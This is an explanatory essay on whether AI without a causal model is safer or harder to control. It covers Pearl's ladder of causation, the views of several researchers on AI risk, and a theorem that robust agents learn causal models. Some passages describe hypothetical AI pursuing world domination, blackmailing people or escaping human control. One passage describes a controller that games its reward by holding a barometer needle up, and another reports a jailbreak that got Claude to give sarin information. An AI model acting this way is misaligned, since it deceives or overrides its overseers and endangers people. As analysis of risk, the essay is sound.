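# Is AI That Lacks a Causal Model of the World Less Dangerous or Harder to Control?

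## What does it mean to say that an AI lacks a causal model?

A causal model represents what causes what, and it can be used to work out the effects of an intervention, meaning an action that sets some variable from outside. Anyone who understands barometers has a small causal model. They know that low air pressure both makes the needle fall and brings storms, so pushing the needle down with a finger won't cause a storm. Machine learning, the family of methods behind nearly all current AI, fits adjustable mathematical functions to large collections of data. Some prominent computer scientists hold that such systems learn which things occur together but have no model of which things cause which. The best known of these critics is Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, largely for a method that lets machines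 reason with probabilities.

Pearl's criticism of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) is still discussed. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *QOTD*, a quote-of-the-day column on the technology site TechRadar, quoted his remark that deep learning has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence" and presented it as the central divide in modern AI. People in the debate over AI catastrophe draw opposite conclusions from the criticism. But "lacks a causal model" can mean at least four things, and a system may fit one description but not the others.

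### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels, which he and the science writer Dana Mackenzie call the ladder of causation. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl gives each level an activity and a notation.

The lowest level is seeing, or association. For example, a shop's records show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. At this level, we ask only how much observing one purchase should change our belief about the other. The notation is P(y | x), the probability that Y has the value y in cases where X happens to have the value x.

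Doing, or intervention, comes next. It concerns questions such as what would happen to sales if the shop doubled its price. Sales records alone aren't enough to predict this, even if they include some expensive weeks, because whatever led the shop to raise prices in those weeks may also have influenced its customers. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets X to x.

The top level is imagining, which concerns counterfactuals. An example is whether a patient's headache, which went away after an aspirin, would have gone away without it. The notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. An experiment cannot settle the question, because nobody can rerun the same evening with the same patient and no aspirin. A model that yields answers at one level also yields answers at lower levels,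 but not necessarily at higher ones.

A barometer illustrates the difference between the first two levels. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm (Woodward 2007). Suppose that pressure is low on a quarter of days, that the probability of a storm is 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.1 when it is high, and that the barometer is always accurate. Someone who sees a low reading then knows that pressure is low and should expect a storm with probability 0.8.

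Now suppose someone forces the needle down and holds it there. The reading no longer carries any information about the pressure, which is still low with probability 0.25 and high with probability 0.75. The chance of a storm is therefore

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.275,

which is just the overall frequency of storms. Forcing the needle up gives 0.275 as well, although a high reading that one merely sees gives 0.1. The needle is an excellent predictor of storms and has no effect on them whatever. Air pressure is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two things go together although neither causes the other.

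The same example also illustrates the third level. Suppose the pressure was low one evening and a storm broke. The storm would still have come if someone had held the needle up, because the needle has no effect on storms. The numbers above don't determine whether it would still have come if the pressure had been high. Under high pressure, one day in ten would be stormy. If all of those days would also have been stormy under low pressure, the probability that the storm would still have come is 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125. If none of them would, the probability is zero. Even complete knowledge of how pressure affects the frequency of storms would not be enough to tell which probability is correct.

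Confounding can also reverse a conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a constructed example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe a drug when they find it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else, so the doctors prescribe rather well. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2 percent would have lived had they taken the drug. In the records, 74 percent of those who took the drug survive, against 32 percent of those who did not. A health official who mistook this difference for the drug's effect would give the drug to everyone, and only 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if no one took it.

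On the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, Pearl recalls coining the operator in 1993 as Set(X = x), before it became do(X = x). It differs from ordinary conditional probability in how it treats the causes of X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that observing X's value gives information about X's causes and about their other effects. An intervention overrides those causes. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, it breaks the arrows that point into X.

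Not everyone accepts the operator. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman objected that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because it depends on whether one changes people's weight by diet or exercise. Pearl replied that the expression refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention and so does not depend on the method. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in the blog review *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), doubted that the operator "makes sense as a general construct", while agreeing with much else in the book. The objection has some force for a variable like obesity, which nobody can set directly, but much less for a needle that someone can move with a finger or a command that a software agent types.

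### Why observation is not enough

The standard way of writing down a causal model is a causal Bayesian network. It begins with a graph: variables joined by arrows, with no chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point. The variables with arrows into V are V's parents. In a Bayesian network of any kind, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

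P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ).

For the weather this is P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines the network as causal if one can compute the result of any intervention by deleting the factors for the variables that the intervention sets and leaving the rest alone. Deleting P(needle | pressure) and summing over the two states of the pressure gives 0.275 again. A network without this property is only a compact summary of probabilities, and its arrows need not run from causes to effects.

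Observation alone may not show a learner which network is right. Suppose a statistician has a century of paired records of needle and storm and knows nothing else about the weather. Low readings make up a quarter of the records, and storms follow 80 percent of the low readings and 10 percent of the high ones. The records would be exactly the same if the needle itself caused the storms.

| How the world works | Chance of a storm after seeing a low needle | Chance of a storm after forcing the needle low |
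|---|---|---|
| Air pressure drives both needle and storms | 0.8 | 0.275 |
| The needle drives storms | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Adding a column of pressure measurements would not tell the statistician whether moving the needle changes the weather. With a perfect barometer, the new column would duplicate the needle's. With a slightly faulty one, the statistician would find that the needle adds nothing to a storm forecast once the pressure is known, which rules out a direct arrow from needle to storm. But three graphs fit this pattern equally well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for any three variables related in this way: pressure may drive both the needle and the storm; the needle may drive the pressure, which drives the storm; or the storm may drive the pressure, which drives the needle. On the second graph, pushing the needle would still change the weather.

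Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models, which are more detailed than causal Bayesian networks. Each variable gets an equation that computes its value from its causes and from background factors outside the model, and the equations fix the answers at all three levels. For almost any such model, complete information at one level leaves some questions at a higher level open. The probability of drawing an exception at random from any smooth distribution of models is zero. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions. Observation alone never settles every question about the effects of interventions, because for any model one can build another with the same observational probabilities but different effects.

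More observational data does not help. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies the missing information, which in one family of systems grows with the square of the system's size, even for a learner with infinitely many observations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) addresses the complementary problem of how much is needed beyond observation to distinguish causal models that fit the same observations.

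Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. With suitable assumptions, passive data can be enough to answer causal questions. If one knows that Z is the only common cause of X and Y, and that Y does not influence X or Z, then P(y | do(x)) equals the sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z), and every term in that sum comes from passive data. Much weaker assumptions sometimes suffice. If the relations are linear, the background noise does not follow the bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes, the observational probabilities determine the direction of every arrow. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, state the general position that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those that suffice for associations. The theorem therefore limits an AI system only to the extent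 that the system learns from passive observations and has nothing else to draw on.

### Pearl's critique and its amendment

In 2018 Pearl thought that existing learning systems were limited to the first level, association. They improve by adjusting their parameters to optimize a score on a stream of data, and if the data are observations, the result belongs to that level. Deep learning researchers often objected that their work is more refined than curve fitting because they take care not to overfit. Pearl answered that "the nature of our objective function does not matter", so long as the system optimizes a property of the observed data and makes no reference to the world outside them. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he called deep learning's achievements "just curve fitting", although he was impressed that curve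 fitting had solved so many problems.

The shortcoming was supposed to appear whenever a question concerned an action the machine had not met before, such as a ban on cigarettes. In a newspaper article, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote that machine-learning programs could not tell whether the rooster's crow makes the sun rise or the other way around. In the Axios article *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, Pearl gave the contrasting example of a self-driving car with causal reasoning, which could adapt at once to a situation for which it had no data. He did not claim that systems without causal models must be weak, and compared them to the Babylonian astronomers, who made more accurate predictions about the sky than their Greek rivals. But the Greek Eratosthenes, working in a tradition of fanciful models of the heavens, thought of an experiment to measure the radius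 of the Earth. Pearl concluded that "model-blind" learning alone could not produce human-level AI, which would need both data and models.

The mathematics behind this is sound, but the conclusion about machines also assumes that they learn only from passive observation. Pearl's own paper names two exceptions: children, who learn the effects of actions by playing with things, and AI planners, which learn them by trying out the actions available. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise place reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, on the second level of the ladder. Reading is a third exception, which hardly anyone was thinking about in 2018.

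Pearl revised his assessment five years later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview for the American Statistical Association's magazine Amstat News, he said he had been forced to reconsider his proof that observational data give no answers to causal questions, because he had not allowed for text that contains causal information. He had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*, in which a captain signals, two riflemen fire, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired? ChatGPT's response initially strayed into a remark that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it explained that the second rifleman would have fired on the same signal and the prisoner would still be dead. Pearl gave this answer an A+. He said the restrictions of the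 ladder "do not hold anymore" because text may contain information from the second and third levels.

The theorem still holds, so answering questions at a given level still requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl withdrew the assumption that training data for AI sit on the lowest level. Libraries are full of reports of experiments, repair manuals, post-mortems and arguments about who was to blame, and a system that learns to predict such text receives the results of other people's interventions second-hand.

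Pearl still had two reservations. The first was that ChatGPT "doesn't have a causal model itself", meaning a structure into which it could fit new knowledge. Given a problem about inoculation with the same causal structure as the firing squad, it would need prompting from scratch. The second was about reinforcement learning, which he placed at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but on Pearl's account it cannot infer anything about a third move it has not tried, or predict the result of taking two actions together from having taken each alone. Chess is not the best illustration, since a program that has the rules can calculate the consequences of a move it has never played, but those rules are a causal model supplied by the programmers.

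Both the concession and the first reservation rest on Pearl's conversations with a chatbot in 2023, which are thin evidence in either direction. "It won't generalize" is a prediction about behavior, so researchers can test it on newer systems. Pearl seems to have kept his broader view after the amendment. The description of Harris's (2026) podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* lists among its topics why large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, will not lead to artificial general intelligence.

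### Four claims in one phrase

The meaning of the criticism that AI lacks a causal model changed between 2018 and 2023, though its wording stayed the same. People who make it today may be making any of four claims.

People who say that an AI lacks a causal model may mean that it contains no explicit causal graph, with variables and arrows an engineer could point to. This is true of ordinary neural networks, and one can confirm it by looking at the design. But it implies little about how a system behaves. Richens and Everitt note that recent agents adapt to a wide range of environments and tasks without explicitly learning or reasoning on causal models. A system may also hold causal knowledge in its parameters in a form nobody has drawn as a diagram. As far as anyone can see, people do not carry such diagrams in their heads either, yet they know that moving a barometer's needle will not change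 the weather.

A much stronger claim is that the system has no causal knowledge at all, so it can answer questions about interventions no better than chance, except where a correlation gives the same answer. The rooster example suggests this reading. It is the easiest of the four to refute, since a modest number of correct answers to questions where the correlation points to the wrong answer would be enough. Pearl gave up this claim in 2023 for systems that learn from text, although he attributes their correct answers to what the text contains and not to a model inside the machine.

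The third claim is that an AI has causal knowledge, but only in patches. Its knowledge is sound on some matters, missing on others, and liable to fail when a familiar causal structure appears in an unfamiliar form. Pearl's remark about inoculation and the chess move that the program has not tried are both examples. *The Causal Description Gap* cites benchmarks on which language models reason about causes unevenly, and offers its own result as one reason why training on observational prediction need not, in the worst case, produce competence about interventions. Patchiness comes in degrees, and no single success or failure can establish or refute it. Calling a system patchy is not informative until someone has found where its causal knowledge is missing or unreliable.

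Finally, the claim may mean only that the system has no model of what its own reward depends on. Richens and Everitt represent a decision problem as a causal network with added nodes for the agent's decision and for its utility, which the agent is supposed to maximize. The ancestors of the utility are the variables connected to it by a chain of arrows leading to that node. Other variables may correlate with high utility, but they do not affect it. Suppose engineers train a controller on a farm and reward it for every dry day during the harvest. In the training records, a high barometer needle and a high reward nearly always occur together. Air pressure is an ancestor of the reward and the needle is not, but a controller that has learned only the association has no basis for telling which one affects the reward. If it later gets an arm that can reach the barometer, it may hold the needle up,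 and storms will still arrive with probability 0.275.

A system could know enough meteorology to answer every exam question about barometers correctly and still have this defect, because its own training gave it a tendency to keep needles high. Conversely, a crude controller that knows nothing beyond the farm might have the right link between pressure and reward. So evidence that AI systems have become good at causal questions in general bears directly on the second and third claims, but only indirectly on the fourth.

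One view is that lacking a causal model limits what an AI can do and so lowers the risk of catastrophe. Another is that it leads the AI to pursue proxies for the goals its makers intended, generalize in ways they cannot foresee, and act for reasons they cannot explain.

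## Who finds the missing model reassuring, and who finds it alarming?

Pearl holds parts of both views. In his 2023 interview with Mackenzie, he complained that ChatGPT had slowed progress toward general AI, meaning machines with the full range of human intellectual abilities, by drawing resources away from the approach he considers right. Mackenzie suggested that the slowdown might be good, since Pearl had said general AI was something to worry about. Pearl admitted that he was torn, saying, "Maybe it's a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid".

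His relief was only about the risk of machines taking over, and he still thought the chatbot could do harm. He said dictators and greedy businesses could already use it to distort data and control part of a population, and he wanted regulation to keep it out of their hands. This kind of harm does not require the machine to have a causal model, because the people misusing it can do the planning.

General AI frightened Pearl much more. He told Mackenzie that he had once felt safe because humanity takes the same gamble with teenagers, whose education usually works but occasionally produces a Putin. He lost that reassurance when he imagined a teenager who thinks a hundred million times faster. Pearl expects general AI to progress as scientists do, by changing part of a theory and testing the result. He said it might try out the idea of dominating the world in the same way and decide that it was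 fun.

Pearl describes a more specific route to danger in an interview, The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*. He says babies play with their toys because they crave control over their surroundings. When the host asked about a robot that would play in the same way and feed its findings to a language model, Pearl replied, "That is indeed the danger." The robot's surroundings would include people, and if it could not rest until it controlled them, it might resort to blackmail. But Pearl thinks a machine without this curiosity would not be generally intelligent. So the experimenting that could give an AI its missing causal model would also lead it to experiment on people.

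Pearl does not expect language models to lead to general AI. But on Harris's podcast in January 2026, he saw no "computational impediments to that horrifying dream" of a machine that improves itself and escapes human control. He also could not imagine a design that would guarantee that such a machine was aligned with human survival. Harris brought up the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine that always remains uncertain about what people want and keeps trying to find out. Pearl called it a nice frame, but saw nothing to stop the machine from bypassing it.

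Pearl declined to put a probability on any of this. People in the field call such an estimate p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. When Harris mentioned that leaders of AI companies put the risk at around 20 percent, Pearl answered that nobody could justify that figure or 5 percent, because nobody has a technical means of predicting whether people can control such a machine.

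Pearl's argument is weaker than his tone suggests. A dangerous machine can be possible in theory and still be unlikely. Pearl also takes a hypothesis about human infants, that they crave control, and extends it to machines. But an AI could learn about causes from experiments that people choose for it, without any urge to run its own.

### LeCun's planners with guardrails

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 for work on the neural networks behind modern computer vision, is the best-known person to find the missing model reassuring. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that he called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". The JLW Newsletter (2026) gives three reasons for his confidence: intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, current language models are not intelligent in any meaningful sense, and engineers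 will build hard-wired guardrails into future systems.

The claim about current models rests on a premise close to Pearl's. *World Models*, LeCun's (2026) slides for a lecture at Brown University, defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention. LeCun says that agents built on language models have no such model. They go straight from a situation to an action and cannot predict its effects. He grants that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but says it cannot clear a dinner table, which any ten-year-old can do without training. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, according to The French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models.

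For future systems, LeCun relies on a different design. The machine estimates the present state of the world, s₀, and considers a sequence of actions, a₀ to aₙ₋₁. Its world model predicts the state that would follow each action. A task objective scores how far the final state falls short of what the user asked for, and guardrail objectives add a cost for unsafe states along the way. If the costs are simply added together, the machine searches for the actions that minimize

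Task(sₙ) + Guard(s₁) + … + Guard(sₙ), where sₜ₊₁ = Model(sₜ, aₜ).

Suppose a household robot has to carry hot soup to a table and picks the route with the lowest penalty. Each second of the trip adds 1 to the penalty, and a guardrail adds 100 if the robot predicts that it will come within a meter of a child. The short route takes 10 seconds and passes a child, so its penalty is 110. The long route takes 16 seconds and avoids the child, so its penalty is 16 and the robot chooses it. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun expects systems of this type to be safe by construction, and that he compares the problem to making airplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation.

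But the guardrail acts on predictions. If the world model doesn't predict that the child will run into the long route, that route still has a cost of 16 and the robot still takes it. A guardrail also protects only against outcomes its designers thought to assign a cost. The design gives engineers a definite place to write a safety requirement, which is an advantage over a system that has none, but it doesn't show whether the requirement is complete. The comparison with airplanes assumes that engineers can learn from crashes, and they could not learn from a failure that ended human control.

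LeCun also finds the missing world model alarming. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told his audience almost no current agents can predict the results of their actions, and that acting this way "might be dangerous". In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he called such prediction the only way to build a reliable agent. The description of a 2026 podcast episode, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, says it covers why he considers language models "intrinsically unsafe". These warnings are compatible with his scorn for extinction scenarios, since an agent too limited to take over the world can still delete the wrong files.

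The only figure attributed to LeCun here is second-hand. The JLW Newsletter puts his estimate of the risk at less than 0.01 percent, next to a remark that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. That estimate cannot rest only on AI's lack of world models, because LeCun is trying to build them. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to do so. He told the Brown audience that in five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. After that, his optimism would depend on the guardrails and on the claim that intelligent machines will not seek to dominate.

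The think tank Brookings turned the reassuring reading into policy advice. Its *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) lists causal and counterfactual reasoning among the known weaknesses of current models, along with long-term planning, memory and several others. It also cites an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It concludes that general AI is remote and that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. Yet it calls developing general AI extremely risky until researchers make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The survey result supports only part of this advice, because researchers who doubt that scaling will be enough may still expect someone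 to find what is missing soon. The judgment that danger is remote also depends on what AI agents could do in mid-2025.

### Marcus on unreliable machines

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus starts from a similar premise but puts far more weight on the danger. In his 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines a world model as a lasting, updatable internal record of some set of things in the world, such as a chess program's record of which piece stands on which square. He argues that language models have no such record and put together their answers from statistical patterns in text.

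Marcus points out that ChatGPT correctly explained that a chess queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. He sees the same gap between stated rules and behavior in safety instructions. Anthropic told its Claude model in hidden instructions not to provide information that could be used to make chemical weapons, but the researcher Adam Gleave got it to produce pages about sarin gas. Marcus says Claude failed because it cannot connect the words of its instructions with a model of human biology or of the conversation it is in. He concludes that trusting such systems with human lives puts those lives at risk.

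The chess example is good evidence that a 2025 chatbot lost track of the board. The sarin example is weaker evidence for his diagnosis. A person who understands chemistry very well can also fall for a clever request and break a rule, so the failure might come from conflicting instructions or training rather than a missing model. The failure still matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the system, whatever its cause.

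The description of Marcus's 2025 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, puts Shapira's p(doom) at about 50 percent and Marcus's at less than 1 percent. Marcus thought catastrophe likely but human extinction extremely unlikely, because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. In July 2025, he raised his estimate to "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*.

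Marcus changed his estimate in reaction to Elon Musk, not because of anything he had learned about world models. Musk's company xAI had just released the chatbot Grok 4 and was struggling to stop it from producing antisemitic and violent text. Marcus pictured a powerful and reckless owner putting a poorly controlled AI into robots and weapons around the world. The AI in this scenario need not be very smart. The limits of current AI therefore add to his worry, but in the same essay he also gives them as a reason to keep his estimate low, because Grok was "hardly smart enough to map out an effective world domination".

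### When engineers cannot model the machine

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, is concerned that engineers have no usable theory of the AI, whatever the AI may know about the world. He imagines a multiplication program that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin and passes 120 tests. Because the table follows no known rule, he argues, the tests show only that those 120 entries are right. An ordinary calculator deserves more trust because its makers can prove that its method works for every pair of numbers. In his view, a large neural network resembles the table because its only full description is a list of billions of numerical settings.

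Worden overstates the point. If the table were wrong on 2.5 percent of the problems that users bring to it, the probability that it would get all 120 problems in a random sample right would be 0.975¹²⁰, or about 0.048. Passing the tests is therefore fair evidence that the error rate is below 2.5 percent, even if nobody understands the table. It stops being good evidence when users start bringing different problems or an attacker searches for entries that are wrong. And a limit of 2.5 percent is far too high for failures that could kill many people.

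Worden proposes enclosing the neural network in a second system that can veto its outputs. That system would need a world model that covers people and institutions as well as physics, because many harmful effects of AI are social. He draws on Scientist AI, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that predicts the effects of actions but does not act. Unlike LeCun, who wants machines to learn their world models with neural networks, Worden insists on conventional software or explicit symbols, so that engineers can prove properties of the model. He gives no probability of catastrophe.

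### Agreement on the premise, disagreement on the cure

| | What current AI lacks | Risk from current systems | Effect of supplying what is missing | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | A causal model of its own | Misuse by people | General AI that people may be unable to control | None given; rejects such figures |
| LeCun | A world model that predicts the effects of actions | Unreliable agents, but no threat to humanity | Safe planning, with guardrails | Below 0.01 percent, second-hand (2026) |
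| Marcus | A stable, updatable record of the world | Unreliable systems in reckless hands | More trustworthy AI | "Maybe 3%" for extinction (July 2025) |
| Worden | A theory that lets engineers predict it | Harm that testing did not reveal | Safer use, if the world model has a veto | None given |
| Brookings | Causal reasoning, among other abilities | Errors and misbehavior of limited scope | Extreme risk until alignment improves | None given |

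Marcus, LeCun and Pearl all think that language models lack something essential, although they do not mean quite the same thing by it. They disagree most about what would happen if someone supplied it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus hopes for machines that combine the causal reasoning of the best scientists with the computing power of modern hardware, and expects them to greatly benefit science. Pearl expects much the same combination to produce general AI, "with the danger that it presents to us". Marcus and LeCun think a better model of the world is part of what would make AI safe, while Pearl thinks it would remove the limitation that may be keeping people safe.

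They also have different harms in mind. LeCun's tiny figure and Marcus's 3 percent are estimates of the risk of human extinction, while the warnings about unreliable agents mostly concern accidents that humanity would survive. Someone could accept all of those warnings without raising their estimate of extinction risk. To raise it, they would need another reason to think the errors could add up to something irreversible. Marcus's reason is the possibility of a reckless owner with a worldwide fleet of robots.

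## How far does a missing causal model limit what an AI can do?

People who are reassured by AI's lack of a causal model assume that this lack keeps AI from doing something important. Pearl's argument was about what a learner can conclude from data. But an agent can act well without answering every causal question, and rules of thumb may be enough. Richens and Everitt, both of Google DeepMind, asked what an agent must have learned if it acts well. They proved that any agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes in its environment, whatever its design and training, has learned at least an approximate causal model of that environment.

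### The decision task

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision. The agent may see some facts about its environment, then chooses an action and receives a utility that depends on the action and the state of the environment. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it sees. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of that of the best possible policy.

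Suppose a controller on a farm can see the barometer and decides each morning whether to cover the hay. Covered hay is worth 0.6 in any weather, because covering it takes labor and slows the drying. Uncovered hay is worth 1 if the day stays dry and 0 if a storm comes, so the controller should leave it uncovered whenever the chance of a storm is below 0.4. With the weather probabilities used earlier, the best policy is to cover the hay when the needle is low and leave it uncovered when it is high. This earns an average of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.825 a day.

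Under ordinary conditions, even perfect performance is not evidence that a controller has a causal model. A controller that has learned only that a low needle goes with storms also scores 0.825, and so does one that wrongly treats the needle as the cause of storms.

Richens and Everitt therefore consider distribution shifts, which are differences between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. They represent the shifts as interventions on the environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as setting it to a fixed value, adding a constant or flipping yes to no. These interventions can be defined without knowing which way the causal arrows run, so the test does not depend on already knowing the graph it is supposed to reveal. The agent may also face a mixture, in which one intervention happens with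 probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot practice under it. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but has to work out how it has changed the patients' diseases and symptoms.

In the farm example, suppose someone jams the needle at low and tells the controller. The chance of a storm is then 0.275, so uncovered hay is worth 0.725 on average, and the controller should leave it uncovered. A controller that treats the needle as the cause predicts a storm with probability 0.8, so it covers the hay and incurs a regret of 0.125. If someone jams the needle at high instead, the same controller predicts dry weather and makes the right choice by luck.

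### How the agent's choices reveal the causal network

A controller could make a few right choices by luck, but an observer can calculate probabilities from its choices under mixtures of interventions. Suppose someone jams the needle at low on a fraction q of days, and a storm is certain on the rest. The controller knows q but sees no readings. Uncovered hay is worth 0.725q on average, since the storms ruin it on the other days. The best policy switches from covering the hay to leaving it uncovered when 0.725q equals 0.6, the value of covering it, at q = 0.828. An observer who knows the payoffs but nothing about the weather can see where this switch happens and calculate that the chance of a storm with the needle jammed at low is 1 − 0.6 / 0.828, or 0.275.

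The same method works for other interventions. If the controller would cover the hay under the intervention being studied, the observer mixes in days that are certain to be dry.

| Intervention | Other days in the mixture | q at which the best policy switches | Chance of a storm under the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle jammed at low | Certain storm | 0.828 | 0.275 |
| Needle jammed at high | Certain storm | 0.828 | 0.275 |
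| Pressure forced low | Certain dry weather | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Pressure forced high | Certain storm | 0.667 | 0.1 |

The first two rows agree and the last two differ, so storms depend on the pressure and not on the needle. If the needle caused storms instead, the best controller would switch at 0.5 when someone jammed the needle at low and the other days were dry. The records of needles and storms could be identical in both cases, yet no single policy is best in both. A controller that always switches at the right point must therefore carry information about whether the needle or the pressure causes storms.

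The full proof repeats this for every variable that affects the utility. The observer starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works backward along the arrows, using the probabilities already found to calculate the next ones. To check whether one variable is a parent of another, the observer varies it while holding the other possible parents fixed, and sees whether the probabilities change. Some variables, like the needle, matter only because the agent looks at them. For these, the observer lets the agent see one reading at a time. The result is a complete causal network, including the relations between variables that the agent never sees.

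There are exceptions. For example, one variable might affect how widely another varies but not its average, when only the average matters to the agent's expected utility. The agent's choices would then reveal nothing about that effect. But such exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence.

In this theorem, "has learned a causal model" means that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model. The agent does not need to contain an explicit causal graph or use one to make decisions.

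### Why small mistakes blur the model only slightly

A real agent will make some mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider one whose regret never exceeds δ. Near the switching point, the two options are worth almost the same, so the agent loses little by switching early or late. In the mixture with the needle jammed at low, leaving the hay is worth 0.725q − 0.6 more than covering it. With δ = 0.01, the controller may switch anywhere between q = 0.814 and q = 0.841. The observer's estimate of the chance of a storm then falls between 0.263 and 0.287.

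If δ doubles to 0.02, the estimate falls between 0.250 and 0.298, a range about twice as wide. The reason is that expected utility is a straight line in q, so twice the permitted loss allows the switch to be twice as far from the right place. In general, the error in the estimated difference between the two options is at most

δ × (1 − Q/Δ)

plus terms that are negligible when δ is small. Here Q is the advantage of covering over leaving under the intervention being studied, and Δ is the same advantage on the other days. On the farm, Q is −0.125 and Δ is 0.6, so the error is at most about 1.21δ. Errors in one probability carry over into those that the observer calculates from it, but for small δ they all remain proportional to δ.

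With larger regret, the observer can miss some causal relations entirely. Once δ reaches 0.125, a controller that treats the needle as the cause of storms stays within the regret limit in both mixtures with a jammed needle, so the observer can no longer distinguish it from a controller with the correct causal model. In the proof for imperfect agents, the observer may miss arrows whose effects are about as small as the regret, but it never adds a false one.

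Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each offered a choice between two actions and contained two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which influenced the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse action was within its regret limit. Even when that limit was 30 percent of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, the procedure found the right causal structure in about 90 percent of environments. Guessing would be right half the time. So the procedure can work even when the agent makes fairly large mistakes, at least in tiny environments. But the experiment involved no trained neural network, and the procedure was given a list of the variables and the full utility function.

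Richens and Everitt also proved a converse: an agent with an accurate causal model can find the best policy after any such shift, for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. If the model is slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error. So a controller that has learned the causes of storms in order to protect hay also has the knowledge it needs to pursue quite different aims that depend on the weather.

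### A very wide set of shifts

The theorem requires an agent to have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including the hidden ones. This standard is very demanding, and the theorem does not show whether any current AI comes near it. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that adapts to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish how much.

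The size of this set also weakens the theorem's conclusion about agents that lack an accurate causal model. The theorem implies that such an agent's regret must exceed the limit under at least one shift, but it does not identify which one or show that the shift will ever occur. The theorem also does not cover some changes, such as new variables appearing in the environment or a new goal for the agent.

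The result does set a firm limit for some training data. A learner that has only paired records of needles and storms cannot determine which network is right, so without further assumptions no training method can make it adapt to all of these shifts. A little data from after a shift may help. Suppose the learner is told that someone has intervened to make storms more frequent, and the new data show no change in the needle's readings. It can then conclude that storms do not drive the needle.

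### When the agent's actions change the world

Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This is true of the hay controller, which cannot change the weather, and of a program that labels photographs, but not of most robots. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) gives the example of a sprinkler controller that gains utility when the lawn is moist and loses utility when water is wasted. Turning on the sprinkler changes the lawn's moisture, so Richens and Everitt's theorem does not apply.

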